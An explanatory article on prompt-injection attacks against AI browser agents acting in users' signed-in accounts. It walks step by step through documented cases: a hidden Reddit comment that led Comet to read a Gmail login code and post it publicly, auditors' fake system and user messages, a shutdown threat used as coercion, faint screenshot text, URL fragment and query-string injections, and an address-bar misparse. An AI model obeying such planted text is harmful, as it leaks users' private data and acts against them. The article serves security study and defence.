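# How AI browser agents are hijacked inside a user's logged-in accounts

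## What a browser agent inherits from a signed-in user

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in language model that can operate it. The user types a request, such as reordering last month's coffee, and the model reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until the order is placed. The part that does this is called the browser agent. Some AI browsers are complete programs, and others are ordinary browsers with an official extension. Comet, from the search company Perplexity, and ChatGPT Atlas, from OpenAI, made the idea widely known in 2025.

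The agent usually works in a browser where the user has already signed in to email, a few shops and perhaps a bank. This access is most of the agent's appeal, since an assistant that stopped at every login page would save little time, but it also creates the security problem. In 2025 researchers showed that text planted on a web page could make the agent act inside those accounts, and in one demonstration they took over an account through Comet. Ordinary web mechanisms that are far older than language models explain much of why this works.

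### Cookies and sessions

The protocol that carries web pages treats every request separately, so when someone signs in to a shop and then opens the order history, the shop's server needs a token to connect the second request to the first. That token is usually a cookie. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the digital-rights group EFF, describes the steps on Amazon's site. After a login, Amazon's server generates a unique string for the user and sends it to the browser, which stores it on the user's device. On later visits the browser sends the string back, and Amazon recognises the user without asking for the password again. Chrome, Firefox and Comet all handle login cookies this way. The period in which the site accepts the cookie is called a session. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a mailbox may keep one open for weeks.

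During a session, the site mostly relies on the cookie to identify the user. When the user clicks a "buy" button, the browser sends the server a request containing an address, some form data, a few lines that describe the browser, and the cookie. No standard field records what caused the click. If an agent clicks the same button in the same browser, the server receives the same kind of request from the same machine with the same cookie.

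A site's operators have some clues that an agent is at work, such as odd timing or mouse movement. An agent could also identify itself, for example in the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a server. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account by the law firm Ropes & Gray of the lawsuit that followed. Staufer, Feng and colleagues surveyed 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI. Even if an agent did identify itself, the site's operators still wouldn't know whether the user had wanted a particular click.

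The courts have so far also attributed the visit to the user. On August 4, 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order that had kept Comet's agent off Amazon's site. The court reasoned that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the agent's help (quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The judges ruled only on the federal anti-hacking statute and its California counterpart, and left other kinds of liability open.

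### Two tabs and a bank

A browser holds cookies for many sites at once and runs code from all of them, so it needs rules about what one site's code may do to another. Suppose a user has signed in to a bank in one tab and opens a forum page containing an attacker's script in another.

The script first requests the bank's account page to read the user's balance, but the same-origin policy blocks it from reading the reply. An origin is the scheme (such as https), host name and port of a web address, and the policy bars scripts from one origin from reading another's data. The bank and the forum have different host names, so the browser withholds the bank's reply from the forum's script unless the bank has expressly allowed access.

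Next the script fills in a hidden money-transfer form and submits it to the bank's address. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie and the bank's server checks nothing else, the transfer goes through. The attacker doesn't need to read the bank's reply, because the request alone moves the money. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. A hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the user is signed in there.

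Web developers have long had good defenses against this. A bank can put a random secret in its transfer form and reject any submission that lacks it. The forum's script cannot copy the secret because the same-origin policy keeps it from reading the bank's page. The bank can also mark its cookie so that browsers leave it out of requests that start on other sites. Both measures restrain code that runs inside a web page, but a browser agent works from outside the page and uses the same controls as the user, so neither restrains the agent.

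### The loop

A browser agent runs as a cycle. Say the user asks when a parcel will arrive:

1. The browser sends the model the request along with a description of the page now open.
2. The model returns an action, for instance to open the shop's order page.
3. The browser carries the action out. It contacts the shop, attaches the cookie and loads the page.
4. The browser describes the new page to the model, which picks the next action, and so on until the model returns an answer.

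*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the head of a company that makes such an agent, compares several ways of describing a page to the model. The simplest is a screenshot, on which the model has to locate the right button. This goes wrong on dense layouts. In tests in October 2025, Atlas's agent sometimes needed several minutes to pick a day from a small calendar. OpenAI has not disclosed how Atlas worked inside, but Vardanyan thought the behaviour typical of an agent that relies on screenshots. The second is the page's underlying code, which is often far too long. One text box, labelled with a weight in kilograms, took more than a hundred lines. The third is the accessibility tree, the stripped-down outline that browsers keep for screen readers. It reduced the same box to a couple of lines with a reference number, and the model could then ask the browser to type into element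 39. Vardanyan's own agent combines the outline with selective screenshots.

In Comet, the browser and the part Perplexity calls the Assistant run on the user's machine, and the AI systems that choose the actions run on Perplexity's servers. The appeals court said the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity and gets instructions back. EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, described the data less specifically, as limited information about the page and sometimes relevant browsing history. In both accounts, only the user's browser contacts the shop.

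The model contributes only a short piece of text that names an action and a target. The browser carries out the action, because it holds the cookies and makes the connection. It also holds the rest of the browser profile, meaning the history, saved passwords, autofill data and extensions that one installation keeps for one user. The model doesn't need direct access to any of this. According to EFF, Comet stores a user's Amazon password only on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity's servers. This protects the password but does much less to protect the account, because the model can request the order page without knowing the password, and the browser will fetch it. A screenshot of that page may then be sent to Perplexity's servers.

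### Why planted text can pass for a request

A browser agent's language model takes in the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's content as one long sequence of text, sometimes with images, and generates a continuation. In a prompt injection, the model obeys text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from the user. The injection is indirect when that text arrives through a page, an email or a file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical user asking the agent to summarise unread mail. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read the message to summarise it, and may then follow the instruction.

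Databases once had a similar weakness, in which words typed into a web form could run as commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. The database parses the command before it handles the data, so the data can't change the command. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Developers can put markers around the page text and train the model to give the user's words priority. Both help, but the model only tends to follow the markers because of its training, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

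A useful agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds on a page. To finish an order, it has to follow the checkout page's instructions, such as choosing a delivery date or ticking a box to continue. These differ from planted instructions in that they serve the user's request, but recognizing this requires a judgement about meaning, which a model can get wrong.

In mid-2025, Comet lacked even the partial protection. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, but they published the steps of their attack and the dates of Perplexity's attempted fixes. The first remedy they proposed was to separate the page text from the user's request, though they did not think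 this would be enough. They wrote that once untrusted text has gone into the model, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe.

OpenAI reached much the same view of its own product. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. A company has little to gain from overstating a weakness in something it sells, so the admission deserves some weight. But OpenAI also said that training against simulated attackers was making its agent harder to fool, and attacks could succeed only rarely even if no one can guarantee that they will always fail.

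### Comet and Atlas

Perplexity introduced its Comet browser on July 9, 2025. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source engine under Google Chrome, so it accepts Chrome extensions and imported bookmarks, as SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025) reported. Access was limited at first, but Perplexity made the browser generally available on Mac and Windows in October and released an Android version in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). The agent sits in a sidebar, and Tech Edition (2025), covering the desktop version, reported that it could handle tasks such as hotel bookings, emails and online purchases. Chaikin and Sahib found that the agent acted with the user's full privileges on every site where the user was signed in.

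Comet is still available in late 2026, on somewhat different terms. In September, Perplexity began requiring what it calls Computer credits for the agent to control the browser, which annoyed paying subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). At the end of November, the company faced a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

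OpenAI released its Atlas browser for macOS on October 21, 2025, with the agent as a preview for paying users. New users could import their saved passwords and browsing history during setup. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other programs and files on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it would pause to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a signed-out mode. Apart from the pause and the signed-out mode, these limits protected the computer but did little to keep the agent out of a mailbox that was already open. The same announcement warned that hidden instructions in a page or an email could lead the agent to steal data from signed-in sites.

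In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to shut down Atlas on August 9. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) described the move as a reshuffle because the agent's functions were moving to a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Findings about Atlas therefore describe a discontinued product, though its successors still browse and sign in on the user's behalf.

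### The user's own profile or a separate browser

Those successors differ in how much they inherit. OpenAI now offers an extension that works in the user's regular Chrome, with its existing cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions. The desktop app has a built-in browser that keeps its own state, separate from the Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A third option, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and starts with none of the user's sign-ins.

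A forum thread might contain a planted instruction to open the reader's mailbox and copy out the latest message. If the agent obeys it in the user's own signed-in profile, the browser sends the mail site a valid cookie and the inbox loads. If the agent obeys it in a fresh, signed-out browser, the same request returns a login page, so the attacker can't reach the mail even though the model made the same mistake.

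Even a separate browser can end up signed in to a user's accounts. Many tasks require an account, and when a cloud-browser task reaches a login page, ChatGPT pauses and has the user sign in through a secure form. The model does not see the username or password, but OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the session persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Someone who signs in to a utility company on Monday and an accounting service on Tuesday may still be signed in to both on Wednesday, when malicious instructions on a page the agent reads could target either account.

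## How a Reddit comment led Comet to a login code in Gmail

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib published a demonstration in which a Reddit comment led Comet's agent to act for an attacker inside a user's accounts. The agent opened a settings page, requested a login code, read an email and posted a reply, all ordinary steps that users take themselves. By the end, the attacker could log in to the user's Perplexity account.

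### From the comment to the code

Anyone with a Reddit account can post a comment, so the attacker didn't have to break into Reddit or run a website. The attacker's comment used a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it, to hide instructions for Comet's agent. Someone scrolling through the thread would at most notice a covered strip of text. The words under it were still part of the page, and the agent received them with the rest of the thread.

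The user opened the thread and clicked Comet's button for a summary. The model followed the hidden instructions as if the user had typed them. The user did nothing more. The agent then took four steps:

1. It opened the account page on Perplexity's own site and copied the user's email address.
2. It opened Perplexity's site again under a slightly altered address and started a login with that email address. Perplexity sent a one-time code to the user's inbox.
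3. It opened Gmail, where the user had already signed in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the attacker's comment on Reddit with the email address and the code.

An attacker who plants a comment doesn't know who will read it, so has to target accounts that most readers will have. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reports that when Comet launched, Perplexity offered it to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and to some on a cheaper one, so anyone who opened the thread in Comet very probably had a Perplexity account. The attacker could also reasonably guess that they used Gmail.

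The user was already logged in to Perplexity, and a site doesn't normally show a login form to someone who is logged in. The agent got one in step 2 by adding a full stop to the end of the site's host name. The internet's naming system finds the same server with or without that dot, but browsers treat the two spellings as different names. Anne van Kesteren (2022), in a discussion of the standard for web addresses, noted that they normally count as distinct origins. The browser therefore had no Perplexity cookie for the dotted name, so the site showed the login form it would show any logged-out visitor.

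The login did not use a password. Perplexity's *Troubleshooting & Support* pages refer to a one-time passcode or a sign-in email, which is secure only if nobody but the account holder can read the inbox. Once an attacker controls an agent that can read the inbox, the code no longer protects the account. Chaikin and Sahib's description also implies that the code worked outside the browser that had requested it. If Perplexity had tied each code to one browser, the attacker could not have used a copied code on another machine.

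### What each open account contributed

Chaikin and Sahib say the user was signed in to Gmail. The trick with the dot makes sense only if the user also had a Perplexity session. They don't mention a Reddit session, but the last step seems to require one. Make Tech Easier's *How to Go Incognito on Reddit to Browse Anonymously* explains that anonymous users can't post, vote or comment. The table therefore marks the Reddit session as an inference.

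| Step | Site | Session it relies on | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the thread | Reddit | None, if the thread is public | The planted instructions reach the model |
| The agent opens the account page | Perplexity | Perplexity | The user's email address, still inside the user's browser and Perplexity's systems |
| The agent starts a login | Perplexity, under the dotted name | None: this step needs a signed-out page | A new login code in the user's inbox |
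| The agent reads the code | Gmail | Gmail | The code, also still out of the attacker's sight |
| The agent replies to the comment | Reddit | Reddit (inferred) | The address and the code, now in public view |
| The attacker logs in | Perplexity, from another computer | None: the code opens a new session | Control of the Perplexity account |

The attacker had nothing until the agent posted the reply, which exfiltrated the private data by moving it to a place the attacker could read. This method was convenient because the attacker needed no server and, to send the data, the user's browser had to contact only Reddit, where the user already was. But anyone reading the thread could see the code, and the reply presumably appeared under the victim's own username. One-time codes also usually expire within minutes, so a real attacker would have had to watch the thread closely, probably with a script.

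Chaikin and Sahib used a Perplexity account, a fairly low-value target, to illustrate the attack. They warned that the same weakness could give access to banks, company systems and cloud storage. They did not demonstrate an attack on any of those, and a bank may ask for a confirmation on the user's phone that no browser agent can supply. The access to Gmail is more worrying than the access to Perplexity because many services send login codes and password-reset links by email. An agent that can read the inbox can often get into other accounts, even ones the user isn't logged in to.

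The user had asked only for a summary, which takes no clicking or typing, but Comet left the agent able to use all its controls. If Comet had given the model only the page text, the hidden comment could have spoiled the summary but could not have made the agent open Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs to be able to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion, and argued that a user should never enter agent mode by accident.

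### Four weeks of fixes

Comet had been available for sixteen days when Brave found the flaw. Chaikin and Sahib give these dates, all in 2025:

- **July 25:** Brave discovered the flaw and reported it to Perplexity.
- **July 27:** Perplexity acknowledged the report and put a first fix in place.
- **July 28:** Brave tested again, found the fix incomplete and sent Perplexity more details.
- **August 11:** Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication.
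- **August 13:** Brave ran what it called its final test, and the flaw appeared to be patched.
- **August 20:** Brave published its findings.

Brave later updated the article to say that further testing after publication had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

Perplexity's head of communications gave a different account, saying that "this vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, which carries the statement, adds that Perplexity published no roadmap showing which weaknesses it had fixed and which remained. Both companies may have been right, since Perplexity could have blocked the attack Brave reported while a variation still got through. Brave's update refers to "the kind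 of attack" in the article and doesn't describe the later test, so outsiders cannot tell how different the successful version was.

Brave had a commercial interest in the outcome because it makes a rival agent, Leo. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, commented on the disclosure five days after it appeared and pointed out that Leo would have the same difficulty telling trusted text from untrusted. He expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely. This is a much stronger claim than Brave's, and one demonstration against one product can't establish it.

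Brave's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its broader warnings, but it matters less for the demonstration, because Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days and never disputed that the attack had worked. Brave later reported problems in other browsers too. Its October 2025 follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, 2025), described a new way to attack Comet, through nearly invisible text in images, and a flaw in another browser, Fellou. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a short page on Sahib's own website, says that this work influenced other companies and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

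### The audit before launch

The security firm Trail of Bits had already warned Perplexity about attacks of this kind. Perplexity had hired the firm to test Comet's AI features, and the auditors demonstrated attacks in April 2025, three months before the browser launched and before Brave had looked at it. Trail of Bits did not publish its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, until February 2026.

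The auditors first mapped where Comet's data was held and how it moved, then used the map to decide which attacks to build. They divided Comet into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the user's history all carried data between the zones. An attacker who could influence how the assistant used a tool could therefore pull private data out of a signed-in account.

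The auditors built five attacks. In each, the user asked Comet to summarise a page that the auditors controlled, and the contents of the user's Gmail reached the auditors' server. The attacks used four kinds of deceptive framing, sometimes combined.

An agent asked to summarise a page often followed the page's directions for doing so. The auditors made a page that appeared to be split into three pieces at separate addresses, with directions to fetch the pieces and join them. The first address redirected the browser to Gmail, where it loaded the user's mail, and the agent treated the mail as the first piece of the article. To join the pieces, the agent had to put their text into a web address on the auditors' site and open it, which sent the text of the mail to the auditors' server.

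Websites often make visitors prove that they aren't bots, and the auditors imitated this with a fake security check. Their page required the agent to visit a second page, which redirected to Gmail, and copy its text back for verification. The auditors also wrote that the site would discard the data immediately and that anyone who failed to comply would be locked out for 24 hours.

The auditors formatted some of their page text to look like a system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions, and the agent often acted on it. In one attack, the fake message gave a new policy requiring the agent to validate pages before summarising them. The agent encoded the text of a "notice" page, which was really the user's Gmail, and submitted it to the auditors' validator along with the page the user had asked about. The validator kept the mail and reported that the content was safe,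 with 98% confidence.

The auditors also formatted text to look like a new request from the user. In this fake message, the user said they had picked the wrong page, asked the agent to follow the steps on another one, and gave it permission to share personal information with the auditors' site. The second page contained instructions to collect the mail and send it off, and the agent treated the earlier permission as valid. Trail of Bits likened this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to gain wider access.

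Unlike Brave's attack, these needed the user to be logged in only to Gmail. The agent sent the mail in a request to the auditors' own server, so it never had to post anything under the user's name. But the user had to ask for a summary of a page the auditors controlled, while Brave's attacker could leave instructions in a comment on a popular site that the user had good reason to trust.

Perplexity paid for the audit, so Trail of Bits had some reason to present its client as responsive. The published account includes a favourable quotation from Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, and refers readers to Perplexity's publications for the fixes. But a paid auditor gains little by inventing flaws in a client's product. Brave, by contrast, had a motive to find fault with Comet. The two teams worked separately, with roughly opposite incentives, and both showed that a request for a summary could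 expose the contents of a Gmail inbox. It is therefore hard to dismiss either result as a product of bias.

Polley said that the auditors' approach had helped Perplexity "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Trail of Bits had recommended a clear boundary between instructions and outside content, and Comet still lacked one when Brave tested it in July. The published accounts don't show whether Perplexity stopped the five attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, or whether a later change to the product reintroduced it.

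### The misspelled warning

One of the five attacks used both a page split into pieces and a fake system warning. The warning threatened to shut the agent down for poor performance if it failed at its task. In their first draft, the auditors accidentally misspelled three words, and the attack worked. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fake and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded that the typos were necessary for the attack to work.

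The auditors didn't explain the difference. Perhaps the model had learned during training to be suspicious of warnings like this one, and the misspellings made the text less similar to the examples it had seen, but that is only a guess. The auditors also didn't report how many times they ran each version. A language model can respond differently to the same text from run to run, so some of the difference could be chance.

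Still, the episode shows that a single test of an attack can establish little. With most software flaws, such as a server mishandling a certain request, the failure will usually recur every time until someone changes the code, so a developer can confirm the repair by sending the request again. With a prompt injection, a change as small as three corrected spellings may decide the outcome. If an old attack fails, the developers may have fixed the weakness, or the attacker may need different wording. In Brave's test on August 13, the flaw appeared to be patched, but later testing showed that the problem remained.

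*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect of rewording injections. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, including Polley, collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. They gave seven language models 1,024 tasks in a sealed test environment with invented private data. The tasks used pages containing injections, most of which came from this collection. Without rewording, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model.

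The researchers then used an automated attacker to revise each failed injection and try again, for up to 64 attempts. One model analyzed why the agent had not complied, and another rewrote the text. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and to 95.41% against Kimi K2, an older open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The attacker had 64 tries instead of one, which could explain some of this increase, but a rough calculation suggests it doesn't explain most of it. The unchanged injections worked on 0.49% of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent tries with the same text would succeed on no more than about 27% of tasks. The revised injections succeeded on 65.23%, so the rewording itself made a large difference.

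Many of these successful attacks only corrupted the agent's answer to the user. Attacks that had to change something in an application, as the reply on Reddit did, succeeded much less often against the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 5 (7.90%) and GPT-5.5 (28.52%). They succeeded on more than half of such tasks against each of the other five. Chen and colleagues tested the models in an artificial setting without Comet's own protections, so their figures don't measure how often an attack on Comet would succeed. Their way of searching for working injections is realistic, however, because an attacker can install an AI browser, sign in to spare accounts, and keep editing a page until the agent follows the injected instructions.

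In mid-2026, security researchers were still finding wordings that worked on released AI browsers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX, a company that sells browser security, had bypassed the safeguards of AI browsers including Comet and Atlas. LayerX persuaded the agent that it was playing a game with its own rules. All six tools LayerX tested leaked sensitive data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026).

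## How outside text reaches the agent as an instruction

The Reddit comment in Brave's attack and the pages that Trail of Bits built both reached Comet's model when the user asked for a summary and the browser passed on the page's text. In the second half of 2025, researchers also delivered instructions to browser agents through screenshots, links and the address bar, and some of these attacks didn't need a hostile page.

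The effect of outside text depends a good deal on how the browser presents it to the model. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, divides a model's input into the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages and files. According to the survey's summary of vendors' documents, vendors want their models to give the developer's instructions high authority, the user's message medium authority, and web pages none. A model should therefore ignore a command on a page, however official it looks, but should normally obey the same command in the user's message. Some of the routes below deliver an attacker's text as page content, and others deliver it as the user's message.

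### Page text that people can't see

When a user asks about a page, the browser extracts the page's text for the model, often from the page's code, which can contain text that never appears on the screen. Comet picked up the covered Reddit comment this way, and Brave found a similar weakness in Opera Neon, an AI browser then in early-access testing.

*Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attacker's page with instructions in a fully transparent element. Visitors couldn't see the instructions, but Neon extracted them with the rest of the page. The user had to open the page and ask for a summary or analysis. The agent then went to the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to the attacker's server. Chaikin and Sahib suggested that the same method could steal credit card details from someone logged in to a bank, but they demonstrated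 only the theft of the email address.

Opera confirmed the flaw but rated it low-risk, partly because its own team could make the attack work only 10% of the time. Even at that rate, an attacker whose page gets many visitors can succeed with some of them. Opera had a fix in place about eleven hours after its staff noticed the report. Brave's researchers confirmed that their attack no longer worked, but neither company said how many times they tried it. The low success rate makes a fix hard to verify. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester would have to see it fail 29 times in a row before the chance of that happening with the flaw still open fell below 5%.

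### Faint text in screenshots

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a website and ask a question about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib showed that an attacker could use this feature to give the agent instructions. They wrote the instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would easily overlook. Once the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the words from the image and passed them to the model without distinguishing them from the user's question. Filters that look for suspicious text in a page's code would miss these instructions because the words exist only as pixels.

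In the demonstration, the user asked who the author was. According to Willison (2025), the agent followed the planted instructions to find the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and then visit an outside site with the email address added to the URL.

Brave's researchers thought Comet was using text-recognition software to read text in images, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet isn't open source. Such software produces separate text, which the browser could label or inspect as a defence before the model sees it. If the model reads the image directly, the browser has no separate text to label or inspect.

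### Pages read on arrival

In the Neon and Comet attacks, the user had asked a question about the page. In Fellou, another AI browser that Brave tested, the user only had to ask the assistant to go to the page. Fellou loaded it and sent its visible text to the model together with the user's request, and instructions in that text could then override what the user wanted.

Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, so Brave's researchers left theirs in plain view. The instructions made the agent open Gmail, read the title of the latest email and send it to another site as part of a web address, according to Willison's notes on the demonstration. This shows that the agent could send information from private email to an outside site after a request unrelated to email. The researchers tested only a request typed to the assistant and did not show that clicking an ordinary link in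 Fellou had the same effect.

### Text after the hash sign

A web address can end in a hash sign followed by more text, called the fragment. Browsers mostly use the fragment to jump to part of a page, and they don't send it to the site's server. Simonovich (2025), who works for the network-security company Cato Networks, showed in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* that the fragment could carry instructions to an AI browser, and named the technique HashJack.

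The attacker takes the address of a genuine site, such as a bank's, and adds instructions after the hash sign. The user opens the link, sees the bank's normal page and asks the assistant a question about it. The browser then gives the model the full address, including the instructions, as part of its information about the page. The bank's staff can't find anything wrong, because the page is unaltered and the browser never sends the text after the hash sign to the server.

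Simonovich tried this on demonstration sites with Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome. The prompts could make all three assistants give false advice or show the attacker's links, though Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link and Chrome often turned links into Google searches. Only Comet also sent details from the page to an outside address in the background. It was the only one of the three that could act on its own at the time. The same prompts failed in Atlas and in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and Simonovich doesn't explain why.

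### Links that carry a request

A web address can also carry information after a question mark, in a part called the query string. A search engine, for instance, may put the search words there so that a link can reopen the same results. Perplexity used the query string to let a link start a conversation with its assistant. In August 2025, the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use such a link to give orders to Comet's agent. LayerX called the attack CometJacking.

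The attacker puts a request in a link's query string, then emails the link or places it on a website. The user only has to click it. Comet reads the query string and passes the request to the model as though the user had typed it. Olejnik writes in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* that opening the link amounts to issuing the prompt under the user's own session. The attacker doesn't need to hide anything on a page, and the request doesn't reach the model as page text, which it might have learned to distrust.

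LayerX used another part of the link to make the assistant consult its stored memory of the user instead of searching the web. In the request, LayerX told the assistant to gather private data and send it to LayerX's server. Perplexity had a check on outgoing data that should have stopped this, but LayerX got past it.

LayerX demonstrated two thefts, one of email messages and one of calendar invitations. It suggested that an attacker could also send emails in the user's name or search a company's shared drives, but demonstrated neither. The mail and calendar data came through connectors, standing permissions that let Perplexity's assistant use services such as Gmail. In the Reddit attack, the agent instead opened Gmail in the browser, where the user was already logged in. Signing out of Gmail would have stopped the agent from reading the login code in that attack, but presumably wouldn't have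 prevented the LayerX thefts if the connectors were still switched on.

Perplexity at first rejected LayerX's report. It later told TIME that it had found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had exploited it (Perrigo, 2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*).

### Atlas's address bar

Most browsers use one bar for web addresses and searches. The bar in Atlas accepted web addresses and ChatGPT prompts, so the browser had to classify each input as one or the other. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) described a way to make it misclassify an input. Jordà's company, NeuralTrust, sells security products for AI systems.

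NeuralTrust wrote a string that looked like a link but contained a deliberate error, followed by instructions in ordinary language. When someone entered the string in the address bar, the error prevented Atlas from reading it as an address, so Atlas treated the whole string as a prompt from the user.

The attacker still had to get the string into the bar. Jordà suggested placing it behind a "copy link" button, since few people read a link before pasting it. A day earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that a user had attacked Atlas through the clipboard by hiding copy actions in a page's buttons. On October 28, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026). That should keep a button the agent clicks from changing what the user later pastes, but it doesn't protect users who click a deceptive "copy link" button themselves.

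In NeuralTrust's demonstration, the agent opened the company's own website. An ordinary link can do that too, so the test showed that Atlas mistook the string for a command, but not that an attacker could do damage with it. Jordà proposed two uses that would do more harm, neither of which NeuralTrust demonstrated: sending the user to a fake Google page to steal a password, and having the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask the user before many important actions, which might have stopped the deletion. Jordà also wrote that text from the address bar might face fewer safety checks than text from a page, which is plausible, but the published test doesn't compare the two.

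NeuralTrust published the flaw on October 24, the same day it found it and three days after Atlas launched, so OpenAI had no time to respond first. OpenAI's release notes up to March 2026 don't list a fix, although the company may have made one without listing it.

### Messages to an extension

When an AI agent runs as an extension in an ordinary browser, outside text can also reach it through messages sent to the extension. The extension may accept messages from its maker's website, and it has to check that they really come from there. Koi Security found that Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome checked too loosely, so any website could secretly send it a prompt that the agent would treat as the user's own.

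The attack, which Koi named ShadowPrompt, chained two flaws together (The Hacker News, 2026). The extension accepted prompts from any web address ending in claude.ai, which was broader than necessary. One of those addresses hosted another company's bot-detection component, which had a cross-site scripting flaw that let an attacker run a script there as if it belonged to the site. Because the extension trusted that address, the script could send it a prompt. The user only had to visit the attacker's page. Koi reported the problem on December 26, 2025, and BeyondMachines advised users to update to version 1.0.41 or later.

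Malicious browser extensions are another risk. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that they could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as the Claude extension. The user must already have the malicious extension installed.

### Which routes a patch can close

| What passes the text on | Product | How the text enters | What the vendor did |
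|---|---|---|---|
| Page reader | Opera Neon | As page content | Opera fixed the reported attack |
| Screenshot tool | Comet | From a page image, mixed with the user's question | Brave reported no fix |
| Navigation | Fellou | As page content, alongside the user's request | Brave reported no fix |
| Page address | Comet, Edge, Chrome | As information about the page | Perplexity and Microsoft fixed it; Google declined |
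| Link's query string | Comet | As the user's message | Perplexity says it patched it |
| Address bar | Atlas | As the user's message | OpenAI's notes list no fix up to March 2026 |
| Extension's message channel | Claude extension | As the user's message | Anthropic fixed it |

In the attacks through the query string, the address bar and the Claude extension, ordinary software put the attacker's text where the user's message belongs before the model ran. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in web pages could have followed this text, because nothing in its input showed that someone else had written it. More training would therefore do little to prevent these attacks.

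Programmers can fix this kind of flaw outright. A link could fill in a question but not submit it until the user presses Enter. An extension could accept prompts only from one exact address. For the address bar, Jordà recommended that the browser reject malformed addresses and have the user choose between visiting a site and asking the assistant, rather than switching silently between the two. Such rules give the same result every time, so testers can check them like other software, and users lose very little. Programmers will make new mistakes of this sort, as Anthropic's did after the Comet and Atlas reports, but they can fix each one without changing the model.

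Page text is different because the agent has to read it to do its job. The browser can label it as untrusted, and Comet's failure to do so in 2025 was an avoidable error. After the Neon attack, Opera also considered separating the user's prompt more clearly from page text. But a label works only if the model acts on it every time, which no developer can yet guarantee. An attacker can also imitate a label written in text, as the Trail of Bits auditors did with their fake system and user messages.

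The browser may also label text with the wrong source. Many pages include advertisements, widgets and other material from outside companies. When one of these companies' scripts writes something into the main page, the browser treats it as the site's own. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) traced who had created or changed each element on 1,270 real web pages and found that the browser's standard method credited 58.7% of the outside companies' elements to the site itself. A label naming a trusted shop could therefore cover an advertiser's words. It would also cover strangers' comments and reviews, which the site delivers as its own content.

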